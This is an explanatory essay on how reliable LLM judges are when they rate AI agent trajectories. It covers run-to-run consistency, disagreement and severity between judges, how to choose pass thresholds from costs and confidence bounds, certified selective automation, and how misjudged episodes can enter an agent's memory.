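In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate chat responses to 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated every response ten times, with some randomness in its output. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating for a response 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent gave it half the time or less.

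The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected response, and some judges gave even the rejected ones an average of 7 to 8 on a scale of 1 to 10. Bunching produces ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same rating in 43% of pairs, and rated the preferred one higher in 50% and lower in 7%. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced the ties to 27%, and most of the pairs it separated came out in the right order.

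To address this, Girrbach and colleagues tried scores based on the judge's internal probabilities, including the expected value of the rating. For a fixed input, these scores don't depend on which rating the model happens to write. The scores identified the preferred response at least as often as written 1 to 10 ratings did, improving average accuracy by up to five percentage points. All of these results are for chat responses, so the figures may differ for trajectories.

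Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero doesn't make a judge fully repeatable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the test unchanged. The outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts.

Most changes occurred where the judge had no clear preference. The verdict changed for 43% of prompts that had ended in a tie in a separate run, and for about 5% of those with a clear winner. If trajectory ratings behave the same way, most unstable verdicts will be those close to the threshold.

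When Yorke asked for a verdict without any reasoning, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed between runs. Perhaps small differences early in the reasoning grow until they change the verdict. But the short prompts also dropped other instructions, and in the basic version the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, which doesn't necessarily make the judge better.

Picking the best of several attempts is even more sensitive to noise than scoring them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight computer-made versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched in 68.6% of cases, but only 16 tables had the same top-scoring versions all three times.

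### Repeated ratings of agents' work

Judges of agents can be fairly consistent. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a separate judge for each aspect of an agent's work, such as the quality of its plan or its choice of tools. Each judge, built on Claude Sonnet 4, rated up to 59 trajectories from a research agent five times each, on a scale of 0 to 3. A person also rated the trajectories, and the last column shows how often the judge and the person agreed after Jia and colleagues merged the two middle ratings.

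| Aspect | Alpha over five runs | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | 0.93 | 35.6% |
| Tool selection | 0.91 | 86.8% |
| Tool calling | 0.88 | 72.5% |
| Plan adherence | 0.83 | 86.4% |
| Logical consistency | 0.73 | 88.1% |
| Plan quality | 0.63 | 69.5% |

Alpha was above 0.70 for every aspect except plan quality. Jia and colleagues also used a different model, narrower questions and a different measure of consistency, so this result doesn't prove that trajectories are easier to rate consistently than chat responses.

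The efficiency judge was the most consistent but agreed least with the human rater. Jia and colleagues suspect that it lowers its ratings for mistakes unrelated to efficiency. If so, it makes the same error in every run, and rerunning it will not reveal the error.

The results on 31 trajectories from a coding agent show how much alpha depends on the spread of the scores. Alpha was 0.62 for efficiency ratings and 0.96 for logical consistency ratings, although the two varied about equally from run to run (by 0.041 and 0.038 on average, on a scale of 0 to 1). Efficiency probably had the lower alpha because its ratings were bunched together, as in the second set of the example above.

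A clearer rubric can make a judge more consistent. Jia and colleagues used a program to rewrite the plan-quality rubric repeatedly and find versions that reduced the variation between runs. The new rubric had more detailed criteria, and alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81. But the search selected only for repeatability, and a rubric that gave every plan the same rating would have no variation. The judge's agreement with experts therefore needs to be tested again after each rewrite.

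### Different judges, the same trajectory

A judge that gives the same score every time may still disagree with other judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs, but its alpha with a second judge was only 0.627.

Agreement between judges also depends on what they rate. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) had three judges rate 200 trajectories of agents navigating a simulated New York. Alpha was 0.648 for how directly an agent headed for its destination, but 0.204 for how easily others could manipulate the agent.

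Disagreement matters most when it changes whether an agent passes. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as customer-support agents on 500 simulated requests each. Five judges rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on five aspects. To pass, an agent needed at least a 4 for both following the prescribed workflow and respecting the company's rules. It also had to bring the conversation to a suitable end, invent no actions and pass basic checks run by a program. The other three ratings didn't affect the verdict.

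Any two judges gave the same verdict 84.2% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.52. Some of the disagreement is probably each judge's own variation, because every judge rated each conversation only once. But one judge, Gemma 4 31B, was clearly more lenient than the rest, with the highest average rating on all five aspects. The five judges rated the best agent, GPT-5.4, as follows:

| Judge | Average workflow rating | Pass rate |
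|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.25 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 3.34 | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.46 | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.45 | 50.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.03 | 58.6% |

The success rate for the same conversations is about one third or well over one half, depending on the judge. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts to check the judges' verdicts against, so the strictest judge may be no more accurate than the most lenient one.

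### What half a point does to the pass rate

A small difference in average ratings can cause a large difference in pass rates. Suppose two judges rate the same 100 trajectories, and judge B gives 50 of them exactly one point more than judge A does:

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average | Pass at 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 3.1 | 40% |
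| Judge B | 5 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 3.6 | 60% |

The averages differ by half a point, but the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% because judge B gives a 4 to 20 of the trajectories that judge A rated 3. The other 30 changes don't affect any verdict. If judge A had rated only five trajectories 3, the same one-point changes could have raised the pass rate by at most five percentage points.

Raising judge B's threshold to 5 doesn't restore the original pass rate, because only 25% of trajectories would then pass. With whole-number ratings, one judge may have no threshold that matches another judge's pass rate.

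### Severity and new model versions: evidence from essays

The most thorough study of such differences used essays rather than agent trajectories. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays, three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

On average, the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points higher than people did, and the most severe scored them 189 points lower. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation alone could choose an unusually severe one without noticing.

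A severe judge can wrongly fail many essays when the cutoff is fixed. With a passing score of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges. Sunkavalli then estimated the judge's average offset from human scores on 100 essays and corrected for it. Wrong failures fell to 10% of all essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

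The judges' differing severity accounted for 16.7% of the total variation in essay scores, while differences between repeated scores accounted for only 7.8%. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but left each judge's severity unchanged. Averaging repeated ratings to get a steadier reward for reinforcement learning has the same limit.

A new version of a model can score noticeably differently from the old one. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, while replacing Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. If trajectory judges shift in the same way, an agent could seem to get much worse just because someone updated the judge.

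Sunkavalli suggests scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions. With 20 essays, this detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect. The tests of this check and of the offset correction were not preregistered. A developer can do the same with saved trajectories. Keeping the old version's ratings is also wise, because that version may become unavailable, as one of the 12 judges did partway through the study.

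### Averages over many trajectories

If a judge's random errors are independent, averaging 90 ratings cuts the random error to about a tenth of a single rating's. Averaging doesn't remove leniency, but this doesn't affect a ranking as long as the judge is about equally lenient with every agent.

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) had two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, rate the same 2,070 trajectories. These came from 23 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, tested on simulated work for a user over several days. Each agent completed 90 runs.

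| What the judges assessed | Agreement on single trajectories | Correlation of the agents' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | Correlations of 0.92 and 0.89 for its two judged parts | 0.993 |
| How far a user would trust the agent | Correlation of 0.89 | 0.980 |
| Whether it did the urgent task first and put off the other (yes or no) | Kappa of 0.44 | 0.950 |

The trust ratings are the fairest comparison. The 0.993 for quality is high partly because that score includes checks by a program, which are the same for both judges. The last row compares kappa with correlation, which are different measures, so the size of the improvement isn't meaningful. Still, the two judges put the agents in nearly the same order despite their modest agreement on single decisions.

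The averages still differ widely. Gemini judged that the agent had correctly chosen the urgent task in 57.4% of trajectories, and Qwen in only 31.3%. The correlations are also high partly because the agents' quality scores ranged from 14 to 67 out of 100, which makes it easy for two judges to agree that the best agent is better than the worst.

The order of similar agents is less certain. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 32 agents on office tasks and had several judges score the files the agents delivered, not the steps they took. Strong agents stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom with any capable judge, but the middle of the ranking changed most, especially for visual work such as slides. Zhong and colleagues warn against mixing scores from different judges in one ranking, because the judges use the scale differently.

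The customer-support results show the same instability. All five judges put GPT-5.4 first, but three ranked GPT-5.4 nano above GPT-5 and two ranked it below. Even with a single judge, the order of close competitors can change between runs. Yorke placed a model in a ranking of 28 after each of three identical runs, and it came 11th, 7th and 11th. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, recommends reading rankings as broad tiers for this reason.

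Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. On visual work, the scores of the two main judges in *EnterpriseClawBench* had a rank correlation of 0.87. But when people scored 24 of the visual results, their scores had a correlation of −0.26 with those of one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sample is very small, but the result gives no reason to use agreement between models in place of a test against experts.

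A judge too noisy to be trusted on single trajectories can still rank systems reliably. Suppose a judge gets 15% of its verdicts wrong at random, for good and bad trajectories alike, and that one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. The judge will accept about 57% of the first agent's trajectories and 43% of the second's. The gap shrinks, but with 100 trajectories per agent, the judge will rank the agents in the wrong order only about 2% of the time. If the true success rates are 50% and 45%, the order will be wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 24% for a perfect judge.

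Suppose a developer saves the second agent's accepted trajectories as examples. Of every 43 saved, 9 are failures, or about one in five. Collecting more trajectories makes the ranking more reliable but doesn't change the share of failures among the examples.

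## Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold usually lowers the share of failures among the accepted trajectories, but it also discards more of the good attempts. Labelled trajectories show how large each effect is.

### Reading the options from labelled data

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 trajectories and found 300 of them good. A judge has rated all 1,000 from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Good trajectories | Bad trajectories | Chance that a trajectory with this rating is good |
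|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 (5%) | 245 (35%) | 6% |
| 2 | 15 (5%) | 140 (20%) | 10% |
| 3 | 30 (10%) | 105 (15%) | 22% |
| 4 | 105 (35%) | 140 (20%) | 43% |
| 5 | 135 (45%) | 70 (10%) | 66% |

Adding up the rows from the bottom gives the result of each threshold:

| Accept | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 270 | 315 | 46% | 90% | 45% |
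| 4 or more | 240 | 210 | 53% | 80% | 30% |
| Only 5 | 135 | 70 | 66% | 45% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but with a threshold of 4, this judge has about the same recall and false-positive rate as the NNetNav judge had on AgentRewardBench.

The usual summary scores don't determine which threshold is best. F1 is highest at a threshold of 4 (64, compared with 61 at 3 and 53 at 5), while accuracy is highest at 5 (76.5%, compared with 73% at 4). Neither score reflects how the developer will use the accepted trajectories.

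With only five ratings, precision also moves in jumps, and no threshold here gives 60%. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a real judge used only 13 different scores for 10,705 answers, so its precision and recall also changed in steps. A developer who needs 60% precision could accept all the 5s plus a random 70 of the 245 trajectories rated 4, which would give about 165 good trajectories out of 275. If the probabilities behind the ratings are available, choosing the 4s with the highest expected values should work better than choosing at random.

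A judge that outputs a probability allows any cutoff, and 0.5 may seem the natural choice. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested this on 292 trajectories from AgentRewardBench, 32% of them successful. Kev-4B and Jev are "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text. All the judges below used a cutoff of 0.5:

| Judge | Area under the ROC curve | Precision | Recall |
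|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.887 | 65% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.874 | 89% | 35% |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.895 | 88% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 0.918 | 81% | 65% |

Kev-4B and Haiku are about equally good at ranking successes above failures, but at a cutoff of 0.5, Kev-4B accepts most of the good trajectories and Haiku accepts about a third. The same cutoff is therefore stricter for Haiku. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's cutoff until its precision roughly matched that of GPT-5.6, its recall fell to 29%, less than half of GPT-5.6's. The areas under the two curves differ by only 0.03, so it helps to compare the judges on the part of the curve one plans to use.

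### What a mistake costs

The right threshold depends on how much a bad trajectory hurts compared with how much a good one helps. Let *g* be the gain from keeping a good trajectory and *h* the harm from keeping a bad one, both compared with throwing the trajectory away. If trajectories with a certain rating are good with probability *p*, keeping one of them brings, on average:

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

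This is positive when

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

So the developer should accept trajectories with a given rating if the chance that such a trajectory is good exceeds *h* / (*g* + *h*). When harm and gain are equal, the threshold is 1/2, and in the example only trajectories rated 5 pass, because 66% of them are good. When the harm is half the gain, the threshold is 1/3, and trajectories rated 4 also pass, because 43% of them are good.

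If each good trajectory counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, a threshold of 5 gives a higher total (135 − 70 = 65) than a threshold of 4 (240 − 210 = 30). If a bad trajectory counts as only −0.5, the threshold of 4 gives the higher total, 135 compared with 100.

The rule has to use the chance that a trajectory is good at each rating, not precision, which averages over all accepted trajectories. When both kinds of error count equally, accepting the 4s lowers the total by 35 because most of them are bad. Precision at a threshold of 4 is still 53%, more than half, because the accepted trajectories also include the 5s, which are mostly good.

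Nobody knows *g* and *h* exactly, but a rough idea of their ratio is often enough. In the example, these ranges lead to the following thresholds:

| Harm of a bad trajectory, as a multiple of the gain from a good one | Accept |
|---|---|
| 0.11 to 0.29 | 3 or more |
| 0.29 to 0.75 | 4 or more |
| 0.75 to 1.93 | Only 5 |
| More than 1.93 | Nothing |

In the last row, a bad example does twice as much harm as a good one does good. No threshold makes this judge useful for selecting examples in that case, so the developer needs a better judge or a better agent.

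The right threshold can depend on how the scores are used. *ClawTrack* (2026), which scores the quality of an agent's process from 0 to 1, uses a cutoff of 0.60 for evaluation but 0.65 for choosing training data, where the trajectory must also have a correct outcome. A higher cutoff for training makes sense if a bad training example does more harm than a trajectory miscounted in a success rate, though the 0.05 difference looks like a judgment call.

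The rule treats all good trajectories as equally valuable, but the fiftieth success at an easy task probably adds less than the first success at a hard one. A developer might therefore accept a lower rating for tasks with few examples.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

With a single threshold, the developer either accepts or rejects every trajectory. If a person can check some of them, the developer can use two thresholds and send the trajectories that fall in between to the person. Suppose each check reduces the payoff by *c* and the person is always right. The average payoff from checking a trajectory is then *p* × *g* − *c*, because the person keeps it only if it is good. Checking is better than rejecting outright when *p* is above *c* / *g*, and better than accepting outright when *p* is below 1 − *c* / *h*.

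Suppose again that accepting a bad trajectory loses as much as accepting a good one gains, and that having a person check a trajectory costs 40% of that gain. A person should then check the ratings whose chance of being good is between 40% and 60%, which here means only the 4s. The 5s can be accepted and everything else rejected without a check. If a check costs only 20% of the gain, the range widens to between 20% and 80%. The person should then check all the 3s, 4s and 5s, and the judge only screens out the 1s and 2s.

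*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that when an agent must either act on its own prediction or ask a human, the best cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) traces cost-based cutoffs to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on systems that may decline to answer and Charles Elkan's 2001 work on learning with unequal costs.

### Allowing for a small sample

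The chances in the table are estimates. With 245 trajectories rated 4, the 95% confidence interval around 43% runs from about 37% to 49%, so rejecting them is fairly safe if wrongly accepting a trajectory is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. With only 100 labelled trajectories, about 25 would be rated 4, and the interval would run from about 26% to 62%, which is too wide for the developer to decide whether to accept them.

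Li and colleagues measured how often this kind of uncertainty leads to a bad cutoff. Their setup uses Jev's verdict when its confidence reaches a cutoff and sends the remaining cases to GPT-6, a far more expensive judge. They wanted the lowest cutoff that loses no more than two points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for everything. They repeatedly drew small labelled samples from 1,850 pairs of answers, chose a cutoff on each sample and tested it on the remaining pairs.

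Choosing the cutoff by the measured loss failed in 40% to 50% of draws, and more labels didn't help. One reason is that this method picks the most permissive cutoff that just meets the limit, which leaves no margin for error. The alternative they tested uses a pessimistic estimate of the loss. For each labelled item, *d* is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right and 0 otherwise. A cutoff is acceptable if

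average *d* − 1.645 × (standard deviation of *d*) / √*n* ≥ −0.02

where *n* is the number of labels. This reduced the failures to about 5% with 96 labels. Choosing a separate cutoff for each of the two benchmarks in the pool reduced them to 0.6%. The cautious rule also has a price. In a live test on two harder sets of questions, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but only by passing 74% of the pairs to it.

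These comparisons were of written answers, but the same precaution works for a trajectory judge. Suppose the developer in the example wants to be confident that at least half of the accepted trajectories are good. A threshold of 4 has a measured precision of 53.3%, but the pessimistic estimate is 53.3 − 1.645 × 2.35 = 49.5%, just short of the target. A threshold of 5 has a pessimistic estimate of 60%, well above the target.

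### A fixed cutoff or a top percentage

A developer can accept a fixed share of trajectories, such as the best 30%, instead of setting a minimum rating. In the example, the developer would accept all 205 trajectories rated 5 and 95 of those rated 4, and about 59% of these 300 would be good.

The two methods react differently when the agent changes. The next table assumes that the judge still gives good and bad trajectories the same shares of each rating, and only the base rate is different:

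| Base rate | Accepted with a cutoff of 5 | Precision | Accepted with the top 30% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 33% | 300 | 24% |
| 30% | 205 | 66% | 300 | 59% |
| 60% | 310 | 87% | 300 | 87% |

A percentage cutoff keeps a fixed share of trajectories, even when fewer than that are good. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which compares two ways of choosing training data for agents that do machine learning research, found a related problem with a relative cutoff, although it used measured performance instead of a judge's ratings. Dropping the trajectories that scored too low relative to the others still let in some degenerate ones, so the paper recommends stricter selection based on actual performance.

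A percentage has the advantage of not depending on how lenient the judge is. If a new judge gives every trajectory a slightly higher score but keeps them in the same order, the top 30% stays the same.

A percentage cutoff needs finer scores than a fixed cutoff does, because ties can make it impossible to pick out the top answers. When Subramanian had four judges rate 16 answers to the same question from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the answers shared the top score on average, so the scores couldn't identify the best four. On a scale of 1 to 100, the number sharing the top score fell to between two and four.

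### A minimum for each dimension

When a judge rates several dimensions, a high average can hide one terrible score. Ding gives the example of an agent that scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its overall score is 3.8, so it passes a cutoff of 3.5. The paper doesn't state the weights, but 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 produce this result:

0.35 × 5 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 1 = 3.8

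A separate minimum score of 3 for reasoning would reject the attempt. In the battery purchase, good scores on the other dimensions could likewise outweigh a score of 1 on whether the agent bought the right product.

Ding goes further and claims to prove that no single cutoff on the overall score can prevent such masking. In the proof, Ding gives one dimension a very low score and raises the others until the average reaches the cutoff, but never checks whether the raised scores still fit on the scale. With two equally weighted dimensions and a cutoff of 3.5, an attempt that scores 1 on one dimension would need a 6 on the other, so it can't pass on a scale that ends at 5.

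One can work out exactly how much a single cutoff *T* lets through. If a dimension has weight *w* and all the others score 5, the lowest score it can have in an accepted attempt is

5 − (5 − *T*) / *w*

With two equal weights and *T* = 3.5, the lowest passing score in one dimension is 2, which requires a 5 in the other. For a dimension with a weight of 0.30, the calculated minimum is 0, so a trajectory can pass even with a 1 there, as in the reasoning example. At this cutoff, a trajectory can pass with a 1 only if that dimension's weight is 0.375 or less.

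A high enough overall cutoff does prevent masking, but it also rejects attempts that have no weak dimension. To guarantee at least a 3 on every dimension, the cutoff has to be 4.4 with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, or 4.6 with five equal weights. Either cutoff would reject an attempt that scored 4 on everything. Separate minimums are therefore still better in practice, even though the proof fails.

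Separate minimums have their own gap. The default in AdaRubric is 2.5 for every dimension, so an attempt that scores 2.5 throughout would pass, although nobody would call it good. Combining the minimums with an overall cutoff closes this gap. Ding compared the filters by using the trajectories they kept to fine-tune a small model, which learned from pairs of a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring attempt:

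| Filter | Share kept | Success on WebArena after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.7% |
| Top 80% | 80.0% | 23.4% |
| Overall cutoff | 72.3% | 24.0% |
| Minimum for each dimension | 61.5% | 27.8% |
| Filters combined | 47.2% | 26.9% |

The minimums did best, but they were also stricter than the overall cutoff. A fair test would have used an overall cutoff that also kept 61.5%. The last two rows differ by 0.9 points, about seven of WebArena's 812 tasks, which is too small a difference to mean much.

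Setting a separate minimum score for each of five dimensions takes more labelled data than setting a single threshold, and every extra test is another chance for a noisy judge to reject a good attempt. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum only for the one or two dimensions where high scores elsewhere can't make up for a low one, such as whether the agent did what the user explicitly asked.

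### Cutoffs with a guaranteed error rate

All the methods so far give a cutoff that worked on the labelled sample. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, ask how many trajectories a judge can decide alone if its error rate must stay within a set limit. Their method uses two cutoffs. It automatically rejects trajectories that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person.

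The error rate for automatic rejections is the share of rejected trajectories that were good, and for automatic acceptances it is the share of accepted trajectories that were bad (1 minus precision). The developer sets an error budget, such as 10%, and wants to be 95% confident of staying within it.

Trajectories aren't independent. Benchmarks usually collect many attempts at each task, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together because some tasks are harder. Suppose a judge rejects 200 trajectories, ten from each of 20 tasks, and ten of the 200 were good, an error rate of 5%. If all ten come from a single task that the judge misgrades, the next batch might contain three such tasks and have an error rate of 15%. Redrawing 20 tasks at random from these 20, with replacement, gives an error rate above 10% about 7.5% of the time. Redrawing 200 individual trajectories does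 so only about once in a thousand times, so treating trajectories as independent makes the judge look much safer than it is.

Gan and colleagues call their method TaskBoot. For the lower cutoff, it works like this:

1. Take a set of trajectories with known outcomes and group them by task.
2. Choose 40 candidate cutoffs, spread evenly over the ranked scores.
3. Draw as many tasks as the set contains, at random and with repeats, and include every attempt at each task drawn. For each candidate, calculate the error rate among the trajectories it would reject.
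4. Repeat this hundreds of times.
5. Keep a candidate only if its error rate stays within the budget in at least 99.875% of the draws. This is stricter than 95% because testing 40 candidates gives 40 chances to find one that passes by luck, so the method divides the permitted 5% by 40.
6. Of the remaining candidates, use the one that decides the most trajectories. If none remains, a person has to read everything.

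Gan and colleagues chose the upper cutoff the same way, using the other error rate. They then checked each cutoff once on tasks they had held back.

### What happens if one ignores the grouping

Earlier methods treat each trajectory as independent evidence. For example, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) guarantees an error rate for a judge of written answers, assuming that the calibration examples are drawn independently.

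Gan and colleagues tested a certificate of this naive kind on 512 attempts at 32 simple web tasks, 16 attempts per task. The correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.80. A standard formula converts this into an effective sample size:

512 / (1 + (16 − 1) × 0.80) = 512 / 13 ≈ 39

The 512 trajectories carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. With a 20% error budget, the naive method certified a cutoff that decided 98% of the trajectories. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the resamples, although the method was supposed to limit this to 5%. With a 10% budget, the error rate exceeded the budget in 6.9% of the resamples.

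The 98% rejection rate is also less impressive than it sounds because only 16% of these attempts succeeded. A judge that rejected everything would have had an error rate of 16%, which is within the 20% budget. A cutoff that rejects 98% of attempts accepts only 2%, so it rejects at least seven out of eight successes. An error budget on rejections means little unless it is well below the base rate of success.

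The evidence against the naive method is also weaker than the headline result suggests. The method failed clearly on one collection of trajectories but passed on the others. In simulations where Gan and colleagues knew the true error rate, it stayed within its stated limit every time, including in three setups designed to make it fail. The 17.5% figure also comes from redrawing tasks, which is how TaskBoot chooses its cutoffs, so the comparison favours TaskBoot. Still, using TaskBoot seems to have almost no downside, since it exceeded its budget in no more than 1% of simulated trials, even with only 20 tasks, and certified about as many trajectories as the naive method.

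Stricter methods are too cautious to be useful. One of them, which keeps only one attempt per task, certified nothing on any of the seven collections in the study.

### How much a judge can decide alone

The main judge in the study is a model with 4 billion parameters. Its score is the probability it gives to "success" as opposed to "fail". Gan and colleagues fine-tuned it on labelled trajectories and then used reinforcement learning, mostly with extra penalties for rejecting good attempts. With a 10% budget, it could automatically reject these shares:

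| Trajectories | Tasks in the test | Base rate | Rejected automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools (τ²-bench) | 84 | 48% | 29.7% |
| Web tasks (AgentRewardBench) | 68 | 26% | 58.5% |
| Simple web pages, weak agents | 32 | 16% | 83.6% |
| Simple web pages, strong agents | 32 | 26% | 75.8% |
| Code repair | 382 | 45% | 0% |

On held-back tasks, the actual error rates were far below 10%, at 1.2% for customer service and 2.7% for AgentRewardBench. If reading a trajectory takes six minutes, the automatic rejections save about 30 hours per 1,000 trajectories for customer service and 59 hours for AgentRewardBench. On AgentRewardBench, the share of good trajectories among those left for people would also rise from 26% to about 59%.

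The shares can differ a lot between sets of tasks. On the calibration tasks, the same judges could reject only 15.0% of the customer-service trajectories and 53.7% of the web trajectories.

Larger models didn't reliably do better. On AgentRewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol could reject 70.4%, at about 100 times the cost, and Claude Sonnet 5 could reject 49.7%. Neither could reject any customer-service trajectories. The small judge couldn't either before its training.

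In several cases no cutoff qualified, or the certificate wasn't trustworthy:

- For code repair, a hidden set of tests decides whether the repair works, and its results never appear in the trajectory. The judge did little better than chance, and no choice of cutoff can make up for missing evidence.
- Two further collections had only 13 and 7 test tasks. TaskBoot did return cutoffs for them, but Gan and colleagues had validated it only down to 20 tasks and don't rely on these results.
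- On the accepting side, the method certified nothing on any collection with a 10% budget. With a 20% budget, it could automatically accept some trajectories only in the customer-service set, where the fine-tuned judge reached 27%.

For now, the guarantee covers rejecting trajectories but rarely covers accepting them. This matters most for anyone who wants to select good examples. A 10% budget for accepting requires a precision of at least 90%, with a margin for uncertainty. In the example at the start of this section, even the trajectories rated 5 are only 66% good.

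A developer can estimate in advance how much a judge will be able to reject. Gan and colleagues fitted this formula, where *A* is the area under the ROC curve of the untrained judge:

share rejected ≈ 1.08 × (1 − base rate) × (2*A* − 1) − 0.05

For AgentRewardBench, *A* was 0.897, and the formula gives 58%. The formula predicted each collection well when fitted on the other six, but seven data points are limited evidence, and two of them come from the collections with too few tasks.

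### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

Gan and colleagues prove that correcting a badly calibrated judge's scores, for example by lowering every score from an overconfident judge, can't change how much their method certifies as long as the scores stay in the same order. This is because a cutoff only divides the ranked trajectories into two groups. If the ranking stays the same, the same divisions are possible, with the same errors on each side, and only the cutoff's value changes.

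The same is true of the invented judge. One could replace its ratings of 1 to 5 with perfectly calibrated probabilities of 6%, 10%, 22%, 43% and 66%, which would be useful because the cost rule needs probabilities. But the options would still be 46% precision with 90% recall, 53% with 80%, and 66% with 45%. Getting 66% precision with 80% recall requires a judge that ranks the trajectories better.

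Some changes that look like rescaling alter the ranking of trajectories, so they could help. Using the expected value of the rating separates trajectories that had the same rating. Correcting scores separately for each type of task can move shopping trajectories above forum trajectories, which amounts to giving each type its own cutoff.

### When to choose the cutoff again

A cutoff is valid only for the judge, agent, tasks and use it was set for. *Dear Algo* (2026), which uses a judge in a search and recommendation system, treats the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold as a single instrument that can be validated only as a whole. Changing any part, especially the model version, means checking the cutoff again, since a new version can be noticeably stricter or more lenient.

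The right cutoff can change with the agent, even if the judge stays the same. In the example, suppose accepting a bad trajectory is as harmful as rejecting a good one. If training raises the base rate from 30% to 60%, the chance that a trajectory rated 4 is good rises from 43% to 72%, so the developer should now accept the 4s. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, even a trajectory rated 5 has a 33% chance of being good, so the developer should accept none.

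The right cutoff also varies by task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Li and colleagues needed a confidence cutoff of 0.8 on one benchmark and 0.99 on another, while on a third Jev could decide every case alone. A cutoff can fail even on new questions of the same kind. Subramanian chose one for Kev-4B using 78 questions that happened to be easier than the rest. On the remaining questions, the combined system was 17 points less accurate than the expensive judge it was supposed to match.

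A change in the ratings is a warning sign that the developer can notice without new labels. In the example, 20.5% of trajectories get a 5. If that share rises to 31%, the agent may have improved to a base rate of 60%, or the judge may have become more lenient. Having the judge rate some saved trajectories again helps distinguish the two. If their ratings have gone up, the judge has changed. If they haven't, the agent or its tasks have probably changed. In that case, experts should label a fresh sample before the developer moves the cutoff, because the new agent's failures may also be harder to recognize.

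## Deciding what enters an agent's memory

A failed attempt that slips into an agent's memory can do damage repeatedly, because the agent may copy it and then store the copy.

An agent with a memory bank works in a loop:

1. It receives a task and looks up the most similar past tasks. Usually an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, measures how similar two task descriptions are.
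2. It reads the stored episodes for those tasks as examples and attempts the new task.
3. A judge reads the new trajectory and accepts or rejects it.
4. If the judge accepts the trajectory, it goes into the memory bank, where the agent can find it when the next similar task arrives.

Suppose the judge gives the battery purchase a 5. When another user asks for the cheapest rechargeable AAA batteries, the agent reads an example in which it sorted by price and took the top result. It may well do the same and buy alkaline batteries again. The judge will probably overlook the word "alkaline" again too, and the memory bank will then contain two bad examples that make the same mistake look correct.

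### Three agents and four storage policies

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much the choice of stored episodes matters. They tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o mini:

| Agent | Task | Test tasks | Episodes in memory at the start | Episodes retrieved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Write code that answers questions about patient records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
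| AgentDriver | Predict a car's path over the next three seconds | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identify the type of attack from network traffic | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

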